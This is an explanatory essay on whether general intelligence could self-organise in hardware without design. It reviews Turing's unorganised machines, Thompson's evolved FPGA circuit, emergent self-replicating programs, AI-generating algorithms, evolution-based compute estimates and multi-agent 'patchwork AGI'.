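# Whether general intelligence could arise in hardware by self-organisation, and how trained neural networks differ from brains

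## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some people think that a large enough collection of simple electronic parts could organise itself into a general intelligence that nobody designed. Brains give the idea some support, because they are made of cells that cannot think on their own. So does the training of artificial neural networks, which produces abilities that no programmer explicitly coded.

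In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, the computer designer Daniel Hillis (1988) considered whether intelligence could emerge from neurons as snowflakes form from water. Water molecules interact by fairly simple local rules, which produce six-sided crystals, whirlpools and a sudden boiling point. If intelligence emerged from randomly connected neurons in the same way, a builder could connect more and more artificial neurons until the network reached some critical mass and began to think. Hillis called this "a seductive idea" because it would let people construct intelligence without first understanding it. He rejected it as a practical plan, arguing that the concept of emergence gives a builder no guidance on how to make such a system and does not explain why it would work. The concept is equally consistent with a vast random network that never thinks.

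Hillis did not think anyone needed a full theory of intelligence before trying to produce it. He noted that physicists can reproduce vortices and turbulence by letting simplified particles collide on a hexagonal lattice, without solving the equations of fluid flow. He had also bred programs that sort numbers, using a simulation that selected the more accurate and efficient programs, then combined and mutated them over tens of thousands of generations. The surviving programs sorted very well, though Hillis could not explain in detail how they worked. Both processes still required some knowledge to set up. The physicists knew that their particles had to conserve energy and number, and Hillis had decided to reward sorting. He guessed that an emergent network would at best be a substrate on which intelligence might grow, and that people would still have to fill it with human knowledge, much as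 they teach a child.

### The terms

In *self-organisation*, local interactions among a system's parts produce order in the whole without an outside plan. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby coined the phrase "self-organizing system" in 1947 for deterministic machines that could change their own organisation. *Self-Organizing Systems* (Gershenson, 2024) gives flocks of birds, vortices and crystals as examples, because no leader or external signal directs their elements.

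Whether a system counts as self-organising depends partly on the observer. Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, show this with a system that can be in four states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. They measure disorder by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is highest when all states are equally likely. When the four probabilities change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, entropy rises from about 1.72 to about 1.97, so the system has become more disordered. An observer who groups a1 with a2 and b1 with b2 sees probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 change to 0.4 and 0.6. Entropy then falls from 1 to about 0.97, so for that observer the system has organised itself. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organisation is a way of modelling systems, not a class of systems. A claim that hardware organised itself is therefore incomplete until its author specifies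 the kind of order meant.

A system shows *emergence* when the whole behaves in ways that its parts do not on their own. The review *Emergence* (2025) distinguishes this from self-organisation, which it treats as a mechanism that theorists propose to explain how an emergent property came about. Authors also differ on how strictly to define emergence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) find no single accepted definition, but they require at least a new and shorter description of the whole that still predicts its behaviour. For example, a fluid can be described by its pressure instead of the motions of its molecules. Researchers who work on large language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots, often use the word more loosely, for abilities that large models have and small ones lack.

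Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, found in physics and chemistry, complex structure comes from many near-identical elements that follow simple rules. The snowflake is an example, since it needs little more than water and cold. In "knowledge-in" emergence, systems such as brains, economies and language models take in much of their structure from a complicated environment, and their components change individually as they do so. If intelligence belongs to the second kind, as Krakauer and colleagues hold, adding neurons will not produce it unless the network also has something to learn from and a means of learning.

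*General intelligence* means the ability to learn and perform well across the wide range of mental tasks that humans can do, including new ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) similarly requires an artificial system to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours definitions based on how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The human range is still the natural standard for this report, because people who expect hardware to organise itself into a mind have the brain as their example.

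*Deliberate design* is a person's choice of any of five things:

- the material of the system
- its wiring
- the rule by which it adjusts
- the objective, meaning the measure of success that a training or selection process improves
- the data or environment that it meets

By this list, "without design" is a matter of degree. Hillis chose the computer, the breeding rule, the objective and the numbers to sort, and only the steps of the sorting programs evolved. Adrian Thompson, who evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip in the 1990s, chose the task and left the wiring to selection. Some engineers deliberately combine design with self-organisation. *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a field called guided self-organisation, in which designers steer a system's own dynamics towards a configuration they want.

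Researchers disagree about how much a designer may choose before a system no longer counts as self-organising. Gershenson and Heylighen require that an artificial system's purpose arise from the interactions of its parts, without anyone explicitly designing or programming it. In a later work of his own, Gershenson lets designers regulate those interactions to reach a desired goal. Krakauer and colleagues observe that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because engineers build or train them towards a target, whereas no one aimed at the piezoelectric behaviour of quartz. The disagreement is mainly about whether a person may set the objective, which is possible even when the wiring is wholly random.

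### Transistors, artificial units and neurons

A transistor is a semiconductor device in which the signal at one terminal controls the current between two others. Digital circuits use it as a switch, either on or off, and a few such switches make a logic gate. A NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1, usually takes four transistors. Engineers can build every logical function from NAND gates alone. A transistor can also pass a graded current between on and off, which analogue circuits use. An ordinary transistor keeps no lasting trace of past signals, so memory has to come from the circuit around it.

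An artificial neural network is made of artificial units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. In most present-day networks, a unit is a calculation rather than a physical part, and the same transistors on a chip perform it for one unit after another. Training changes the weights, which are numbers in memory, but does not change the chip's circuits.

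A biological neuron is a living cell whose branches, called dendrites, receive and combine signals from other neurons. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the cell typically sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre called the axon. The spike influences other neurons through junctions called synapses, whose strength can change with experience, so learning alters the same physical parts that carry the signal.

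### Turing's unorganised machines

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, Alan Turing considered what a mass of randomly connected parts would do, forty years before Hillis wrote. The laboratory's director dismissed the report as a "schoolboy essay", according to Teuscher and Sanchez's *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas*, and it stayed unpublished until 1968.

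Turing's simplest machine, the A-type, consists of identical units, each with two inputs that come from units chosen at random. Every unit is in state 0 or 1, and a central clock updates them all together. At each tick, a unit multiplies the states that its two input units had at the previous tick and subtracts the product from 1, which is the NAND operation. Teuscher and Sanchez point out that in modern hardware, Turing's unit amounts to a NAND gate followed by a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one bit until the next tick.

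In a network of three units, the draw might connect unit 1 to units 2 and 3, both leads of unit 2 to unit 1, and unit 3 to units 1 and 2. The table shows how this network changes from two starting states that differ only in unit 1. Each group of digits gives the states of units 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Clock tick | Starting from 1 1 0 | Starting from 0 1 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
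| 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 |

In the middle column, unit 1 computes 1 − (1 × 0) = 1 at the first tick, while units 2 and 3 each compute 1 − (1 × 1) = 0. After one more tick, the values in this column stop changing. The values in the right-hand column alternate between all ones and all zeros forever.

The network has no task yet, so neither run can count as a success or a failure. If a person treats the starting state of unit 1 as the input and reads unit 3 at tick 4, the output matches the input, and the network works as a memory. Reading unit 2 at tick 3 gives the opposite digit, so the network works as an inverter. Reading unit 3 at tick 3 gives 1 for either input, which is not useful. The random wiring produces the same activity whichever unit the person reads, so the task comes from the person's choice of what to read and when.

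Turing expected large A-type machines to behave in very complicated ways, though he noted that a machine of N units has only 2^N possible states and must eventually repeat itself. Bull, Holley and colleagues (2012), in *Toward Turing's A-type Unorganised Machines in an Unconventional Substrate*, simulated 100 random networks at each of several sizes. The networks typically settled within about 15 ticks, and in the larger ones every unit then changed state at every tick. Any A-type machine can alternate like this, however it is wired, because when every unit is at 1, they all switch to 0 at the next tick and then back to 1. At the sizes simulated, adding units did not bring these networks closer to performing a task, which is evidence against the critical-mass idea for units of this kind.

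Bull and colleagues found that the same kind of network could do useful logic. They started with 20 random networks and gave each a point for every correct answer. Each network copied parts of the others, with occasional errors, and was more likely to copy from those with high scores. One task was a multiplexer, in which two input bits determine which of four other bits the network must return. The search found networks that answered all 64 possible inputs correctly, but it relied on a scoring rule that the experimenters had written.

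Turing wanted to organise a random network after building it, without taking it apart. He placed a small device of three units in every connection and called this a B-type machine. Depending on its stored state, the device inverts each signal that passes, puts out a constant 1 (which in effect cuts the connection), or alternates between the two. Two extra input leads on each device let an outside agent set its state. Turing called this "interference" and likened it to education. He was mainly concerned with "paper interference", the communication of information to a machine, and said little about "screwdriver interference", the replacement of its parts.

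Turing believed that a B-type machine with enough units and suitable settings could do any required job. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, point out that this is wrong for the machine as he defined it. An open connection inverts its signal, and a NAND of two inverted signals is an OR of the originals. OR gates alone cannot make an inverter, so the machine cannot compute some logical functions. This is easily fixed by putting two devices in series on each connection, which cancels the inversion and restores the NAND.

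More seriously, Turing had no procedure for finding the right settings. A B-type machine that starts from 50 units has 100 modifiable connections, each either open or cut, which gives about 10^30 combinations. *Unorganized machines and the brain* notes that most of these do nothing useful. Each change is also all or nothing. Copeland and Proudfoot attribute the success of later training methods to weights, or some equivalent, that a program can alter by small amounts, moving the network smoothly towards the behaviour its trainer wants.

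Turing used another design, the P-type, to look for a teaching method. It has one input for reward and one for punishment. Reward makes the tentative entries in its table of instructions permanent, and punishment cancels them. He trained such a machine, with an external memory attached, into a universal computer, which can carry out any computation its memory allows. He found the method "perhaps a little disappointing", since it was not much like teaching a child. Copeland and Proudfoot add that the method required considerable intelligence from the trainer.

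Turing's B-type scheme leaves little on the list of five things for the network to supply. An engineer supplies the units and the switches, and the pattern of connections is random. The teacher provides the objective and the lessons, and also has to work out which switches to change, because the scheme has no rule for adjusting them.

Turing thought the infant's cortex was also an unorganised machine, which a fairly simple set of genes could specify and upbringing then organises. He inferred that a wolf that acquired a human cortex by mutation would probably gain no advantage, because no one would organise it. He thought the mutation might help among wolves that already had speech.

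### Transistors and design as separate questions

The idea that general intelligence could arise in hardware by self-organisation raises two questions. The first is whether a machine made of transistors could have general intelligence, however it came about. The second is whether such a machine could come about without people choosing its wiring, learning rule, objective and other parts of its design.

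Whether transistors suffice for general intelligence and whether it can arise without design are separate questions. Engineers who built a generally intelligent machine by choosing all five things would have proved that transistors suffice, but they would have learned nothing about whether design is necessary. General intelligence can arise without a human designer, since no person chose the brain's material, its wiring or the pressures of natural selection. But brains are the only proof of this, and they are made of living cells and took a very long time to evolve.

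Turing's report contains separate arguments about the material and the design. He held that electronic circuits have the essential properties of nerves because they can transmit and store information, and that their speed might outweigh the nerve's compactness, durability and low energy consumption. For the design, he relied on a teacher. The failure of every random network ever built to do anything useful would not affect his argument about circuits.

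## Evolved circuits and evolving populations of programs

Turing believed that suitable settings would organise a randomly connected machine, but he had no procedure for finding them. Artificial selection, which Hillis used to breed his sorting programs, is such a procedure. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used it to configure a physical chip, without simulation. The resulting circuit did something many people had thought impossible, and Thompson could not fully explain how it worked.

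### Thompson's circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections a user sets by writing bits into the chip's memory. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, of which Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, compute a simple logical function of them, and pass on either the result or an incoming signal. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits specified a whole circuit. No configuration could damage the chip, so a computer could try any string.

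The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output steady at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by timing the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the 10 kHz wave repeats every 0.1 milliseconds. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals at least 20,000 times longer than the delay in any of its parts.

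The search went as follows:

1. The computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip in turn and scored the circuit's behaviour.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation.
4. It made the other 49 strings from parents that it picked according to rank, so that the best string could expect twice as many offspring as the middling one. It usually spliced two parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.
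5. It went back to step 2.

To score a circuit, the apparatus played ten half-second tones in random order, five of each frequency. During each tone an analogue integrator added up the output voltage, giving a reading i. The score was

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz tones) |

where k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. The formula rewards any difference between the average output for one tone and the average output for the other. Because of the absolute value, it did not matter which tone produced the high voltage.

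Thompson's choice of this measure was decisive. His earlier experiments failed when he checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a logical 0. With that test, a circuit whose voltage differs slightly between the tones may score no better than one that does not respond to them, so selection cannot favour it. When Thompson set the measure's two constants to 1, small measurement effects gave circuits that merely connected the input to the output a score slightly above zero, and the search got stuck on them. He adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero. He remarked that developing a suitable evaluation "can also be a non-trivial task".

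No circuit in the first generation showed any ability to do the task. The table shows how the best circuit behaved at later points.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 V | steady 5 V |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | high, with occasional drops | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high, irregular | mostly low, irregular |
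| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | steady 0 V, apart from rare spikes | steady 5 V, apart from rare spikes |

The spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson continued the search to generation 5,000, saw no further change, and took that generation's best circuit as the final one.

Fifty circuits in each of 5,000 generations make 250,000 trials. At five seconds each, they take about 14 and a half days, which fits Thompson's report that the experiment lasted two to three weeks. There are 2^1800 possible configurations, or about 7 × 10^541, so the search tried roughly one in 3 × 10^536 of them. Many different configurations may do the job, and the search succeeded because it used the score to reach one through small improvements. The 50 strings had become nearly alike before fitness began to rise, so most of the progress came from modifying a single lineage.

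Digital designers keep transistors either fully on or fully off, and they use clocks and restrict feedback so that this simplification holds. The search had no such restrictions. The working circuit used the continuous voltages that its cells produced when they fed back into one another, so it was not a logic circuit in the usual sense. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would have looked "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

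To find which cells the circuit needed, Thompson then used a program that picked cells at random, fixed their outputs at a constant 0 or 1, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

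Reliance on such effects made the circuit sensitive to its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump to 5 volts. He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the chip. The best circuit's fitness fell by about 7 per cent, though another circuit came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. A perfect circuit evolved in the new position within 100 more generations.

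Thompson planned to make later circuits more robust by scoring each candidate on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. But artificial selection did not become a normal way to design digital electronics. Larger circuits need longer bit strings and more thorough tests, which slow the search. The manufacturer, Xilinx, also withdrew the chip family within a few years, and an arbitrary configuration could cause a short circuit on many of its successors. Researchers who continued with evolvable hardware mostly searched in simulation or restricted the search to safe, ready-made blocks. Their best-known practical success is an antenna that NASA engineers evolved in simulation and flew on three small satellites in 2006.

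In this experiment, the hardware organised its own wiring but little else. Selection found the circuit within the grid of connections that Xilinx had provided, and the circuit exploited properties of the silicon that nobody had specified. Thompson chose the chip, the selection procedure, the objective and the tones. He could leave the wiring to a search only by taking great care over the measure of success.

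### Programs that began to copy themselves

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues used no measure of success. They wanted to know whether self-copying programs would arise from random ones if nobody rewarded copying. Earlier experimenters had usually started with a program that could already copy itself. In the 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray put a self-copying program he had written by hand into the simulated world Tierra, and studied the parasites and other variants that evolved from it. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions one exception, the computer scientist John Koza, who found self-copying programs by searching randomly among Lisp programs.

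In the 2024 experiments, which ran on ordinary computers, the interacting parts were programs. Each simulation began with 131,072 (2^17) programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programming language, BFF, has ten instructions. They move two pointers left or right, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and mark the start and end of a loop. The other 246 byte values do nothing when executed. Instructions and data occupy the same string, so a running program can overwrite itself.

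In every round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random and joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes. It ran this string until the program ended or had read 8,192 characters, then cut it in half and returned both halves to the population. It also changed some bytes at random, 0.024 per cent of them in the standard setting. The computer never scored or removed programs, so a program could disappear only when another program or a mutation overwrote it.

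To detect when copies of one program had taken over, the experimenters defined "high-order entropy" as the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes minus the length, per byte, of the shortest description of the whole string. They approximated that length with a standard compression program. Random bytes have high entropy but cannot be compressed, so the difference is close to zero. If one program has filled the population, the bytes may still be varied, but the whole string compresses to very little, so the difference is large.

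In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs. In one replicator the experimenters examined, a short loop copies a byte into the neighbouring program, moves one pointer to the right and the other to the left, and repeats. The copy comes out backwards, but this does no harm because the replicator reads the same in both directions. Once such a program exists, it can turn neighbouring programs into copies of itself, which can then do the same.

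The chance presence of a replicator at the start does not explain the result. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found a takeover in only 3. A hand-written replicator placed in the population took over in 22 per cent of runs of the same length, so an existing replicator had time to spread. Mutation was not essential either, since about half of the long runs with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings produced a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

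A later study, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), weakened this conclusion. The team, which included two members of the original one, developed a test that detects a single replicator before it has spread. This let them separate the first appearance of a replicator from its takeover of the population, which the earlier measure had not distinguished. They counted how many programs each method had to examine before the first replicator appeared.

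| Method | Programs examined, on average |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs (BFF) | 5,000,000 |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random programs, bytes as frequent as in BFF shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction was about six times as fast as drawing bytes with no bias, but random programs with a suitable mixture of bytes were much faster still. This is partly because a 64-byte program in the original language contains on average only two or three instructions when all byte values are equally likely, but 32 when a coin flip decides whether each byte is an instruction. The value 64 also helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program apart. Knierim and colleagues also tried changing only a small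 share of bytes at each step, as gradual mutation would. At a rate of 1 in 200, the best mixture still needed only 1.9 million programs.

They also cancelled interactions that assembled longer pieces of code from pieces copied earlier. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under tight limits on copying and much more slowly when the limit ruled out copying altogether, but they no longer took over. So replicators need interaction to spread, but chance is enough to produce the first one. The replicator was still unplanned, since nobody wrote it, but in this system at least, interaction among simple parts was not an especially powerful way to find something new.

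The choice of language also strongly affects whether replicators emerge. In a version of Forth, a simple replicator needs only one byte, and replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost all runs. Replicators also emerged from random code in a software emulation of the Z80, a real microprocessor. There, programs that copied themselves with one kind of instruction often gave way to more robust ones that used another. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can still express any computation, none appeared in billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the experimenters could write was 60 bytes long, but none arose even in a variant that allowed one of 25 bytes. Hand-written replicators spread readily in both versions. Evidently a system can support self-copying programs and still have almost no chance of producing one.

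These experiments are among the clearest cases of order arising without a human-set objective, although people supplied the language, the pairing procedure and the computer. The resulting programs are far from intelligent. Programs that copy themselves well become common in such a population, and a program of a dozen instructions can do that without learning anything. To get evolving programs to perform other computations, the designers of Avida, a successor to Tierra, gave extra running time to those that did so, which amounts to an objective. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity can arise spontaneously in such systems, and whether people could guide it towards useful functions.

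### Algorithms that would generate AI

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes to aim an open-ended search of this kind at general intelligence. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber's AI laboratory, contrasts two ways of building it. On the "manual" path, researchers discover each necessary component and then work out how to combine dozens or hundreds of them. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would discover the components itself. It would need to do three things:

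- search for the architecture of neural networks, meaning how their units are arranged and connected
- search for the learning algorithms that the networks use
- generate the environments in which they learn

Clune's main evidence is the history of machine learning. Computer vision researchers first wrote programs by hand. Later they designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the whole process from data, with better results. By 2019 automated searches had also found network architectures that beat the best human designs on two standard tests of image recognition. Clune expected automated methods to outperform human design of learning algorithms and environments too. He thought, with high uncertainty, that the automated path was somewhat more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first.

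The proposal would remove people from more of the design than Thompson did, but not from all of it. Clune accepts that researchers may have to supply the "materials" of the networks, such as the types of artificial neuron, along with some settings of the search. He considers the automatic generation of environments the hardest part, and little work on it existed when he wrote. The outer search also needs a criterion for selecting better learning algorithms. An experimenter has to provide this criterion or create conditions in which it arises, as it did among the self-copying programs. The examples from image recognition do not help with this, because people had already decided which answers were correct.

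Clune's second reason for the approach is that it has worked once. Natural selection, a very simple process, began with the simplest replicators and eventually produced the human mind.

### The argument from natural evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers summarises this argument as follows: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people probably can too before long, so they will probably produce human-level AI before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before any engineer achieved it.

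In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate two arguments that this wording can express. The first is that if a blind process found intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely difficult, so engineers will solve it somehow. This argument doesn't show whether design is necessary, since the engineers might design everything. The second is that people could rerun something like evolution on fast enough computers and get a comparable result. This second argument does support intelligence without a designer, but it depends on how much computation the rerun would take.

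The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it might take to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its reference points, the evolution anchor, is the amount of computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation on numbers with a decimal point.

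Her calculation has two factors. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. For the amount of computation at any one time, she turns to nematodes, which are tiny worms. About 10^21 of them are alive, and she assumes that the nervous system of each performs about 10^4 FLOP per second, for a total of 10^25. All human brains today come to a little less on her figures, 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, and for most of the past there were far fewer humans. The result is

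10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast. The gap is a factor of 10^18. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10 per cent weight. Another of her anchors, as Epoch AI summarises it, counts only the computation one human brain performs by age 32. It leaves out the computation evolution used to produce that brain, which the evolution anchor includes.

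Shulman and Bostrom had earlier made a similar estimate from insects. They take 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each and multiply by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP for each second of simulated time. To simulate a billion years of these neurons in one year, a computer would need to run at 10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37 FLOP per second. Varying the detail of the neuron model gives a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. Multiplying these speeds by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives totals of about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's estimate, which is also a total, falls towards the lower end of this range.

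Both estimates count only nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that neurons need something to respond to, so a rerun of evolution would have to simulate a world as well. Training AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, required keeping track of the board as well as the network. A world like Minecraft's would add almost nothing to the computation needed. A planet with a realistic atmosphere might add far more than all the brains on it. Sempere does not know how simple a world could be and still give rise to intelligence.

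Other estimates show how much depends on this. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review of such criticisms, Ahuja and Schmidt try to avoid simulating anything. They calculate how much computation the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun could have powered. The limit would be 6 × 10^40 FLOP at the energy efficiency of a human brain, and 2 × 10^40 at that of the whole human body. Both limits are lower than Cotra's estimate, though only by a factor of two to five, so at least one of the calculations must be off. If each operation used the theoretical minimum of energy, the limit would be 10^45 FLOP. They also list an estimate of 10^60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

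Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need such a faithful copy of nature. Much of natural selection went into things other than intelligence, such as contests between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An experimenter could skip the evolution of metabolism, set a smooth series of intelligence tests, and use an abstract environment in place of a physical one. They say this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. In 2012 they thought that without a large reduction, the computation would remain out of reach even after another century of chips improving at the usual rate.

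Nearly all of these savings depend on decisions a person would make, such as which tests to set, which environment to use and which parts of biology to leave out. Rerunning evolution becomes feasible largely to the extent that people design the objective and the environment, as Thompson did on a small scale. A search in which people designed neither would need something closer to the full amount of computation.

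The computation needed also falls as algorithms improve, at a rate forecasters have found hard to predict. Cotra's central forecast for transformative AI was in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, that now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because the efficiency of training algorithms roughly tripled each year, where Cotra had assumed growth of about 30 per cent. With spending and cheaper chips included, the effective computation available for training grew 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold. Closing a gap of 10^18 would take about 32 years at the slower rate and about 17 at the faster one, if either could last that long. This progress came from better ways to train networks that people had designed, towards objectives that people had chosen, so although it makes general intelligence by training seem closer, it does not show that an undirected search would produce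 it.

### Why observers always find that evolution succeeded

Even a perfect estimate of the computation evolution used on Earth might be a poor guide to how much is needed to evolve intelligence, because it describes one planet on which evolution succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. If intelligence is "non-hard", a smooth path of small improvements leads to it, and it appears on most planets that have life. If it is "hard", it appears on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, every civilisation that considers how intelligence arose will find that evolution produced its ancestors, so it may not be able to tell from that alone which case is true.

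Whether it does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. A person who knows this finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms and must decide what to believe about how the coin landed.

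On the *self-sampling assumption*, she reasons as if she were chosen at random from the people who exist. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms given heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance of being there given tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. On the *self-indication assumption*, her existence is also evidence for the possibility with more people in it. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she looks at the room number, and seeing the number brings the odds back to even.

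The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence is not hard to evolve, because a universe in which intelligence is common contains vastly more observers like us. Someone who first thought that evolving intelligence was equally likely to be hard or not hard would end up favouring "not hard" by a factor of about 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to draw such a strong empirical conclusion almost without looking at the evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the existence of human intelligence does not change the odds.

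Self-sampling still allows abilities that evolved more than once to count as evidence. Observers must find that every step towards their own intelligence happened at least once, but they need not find that any step happened twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and the use of tools. Crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also became capable learners and tool users. If these abilities had needed extraordinary luck, they would probably not have evolved several times on one planet.

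This evidence has limits. All these animals inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, and such nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. The brain of an octopus or a crow may also work in a way that further evolution could not extend to the human level, much as a chess program cannot be extended into a general intelligence. Human-level intelligence has appeared only once, although humans may have prevented a second case by occupying the niche. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many particular ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, but is still compatible with it being extremely hard.

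General intelligence arose without a designer, and this objection about observers doesn't change that. But it is uncertain how often the same process would succeed if repeated. According to one criticism in Ahuja and Schmidt's list, the correction could be up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to as much as 10^47 FLOP. If intelligence were as rare as in the "hard" case, no amount of computation on Earth would be enough, and an unguided search would fail even though evolution once succeeded.

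### General intelligence from interacting agents

Unlike evolution, which starts from parts with no intelligence, a newer proposal starts from parts that already have a good deal of it. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. An agent here is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with tools such as a search engine. The paper calls the result "patchwork AGI".

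Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent receives the request and divides the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results. Each agent has a skill or tool that the others lack, so together they can produce a report that none could produce alone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that if enough agents with enough different skills could find and hire one another, the network might be able to do any task that people routinely do.

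Tomašev and colleagues think businesses will often choose cheaper specialist agents, and software that sends each job to the right one, because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks. Standard protocols now let agents exchange messages and use each other's tools, which makes them easier to connect. The network could gain general ability slowly as agents join, or suddenly when someone introduces a better method of dividing up work. This might happen without a central coordinator if agents buy skills from one another. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice at first, because developers usually test single systems and not the network that those systems form.

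This would be self-organisation in a limited sense. The connections between agents and the general ability of the whole could arise without anyone planning them, but the agents would still be deliberately designed. Companies choose their networks, training methods, objectives and most of their data, and write the protocols. In Krakauer and colleagues' terms, this is clearly "knowledge-in" emergence, since each part already contains what it learned from a vast amount of human text. It offers little support for the idea that simple electronic parts could do the same.

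The evidence for the hypothesis is mostly indirect. Tomašev and colleagues point to companies, markets and research institutions, which solve problems that no individual member could. These are good examples of collective ability, but their members were already generally intelligent. The financial report shows that a group can have a skill its members lack, though a person could easily have designed the division of labour, and one agent with all four tools might have done as well. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiment in which general intelligence emerged from agents that lacked it.

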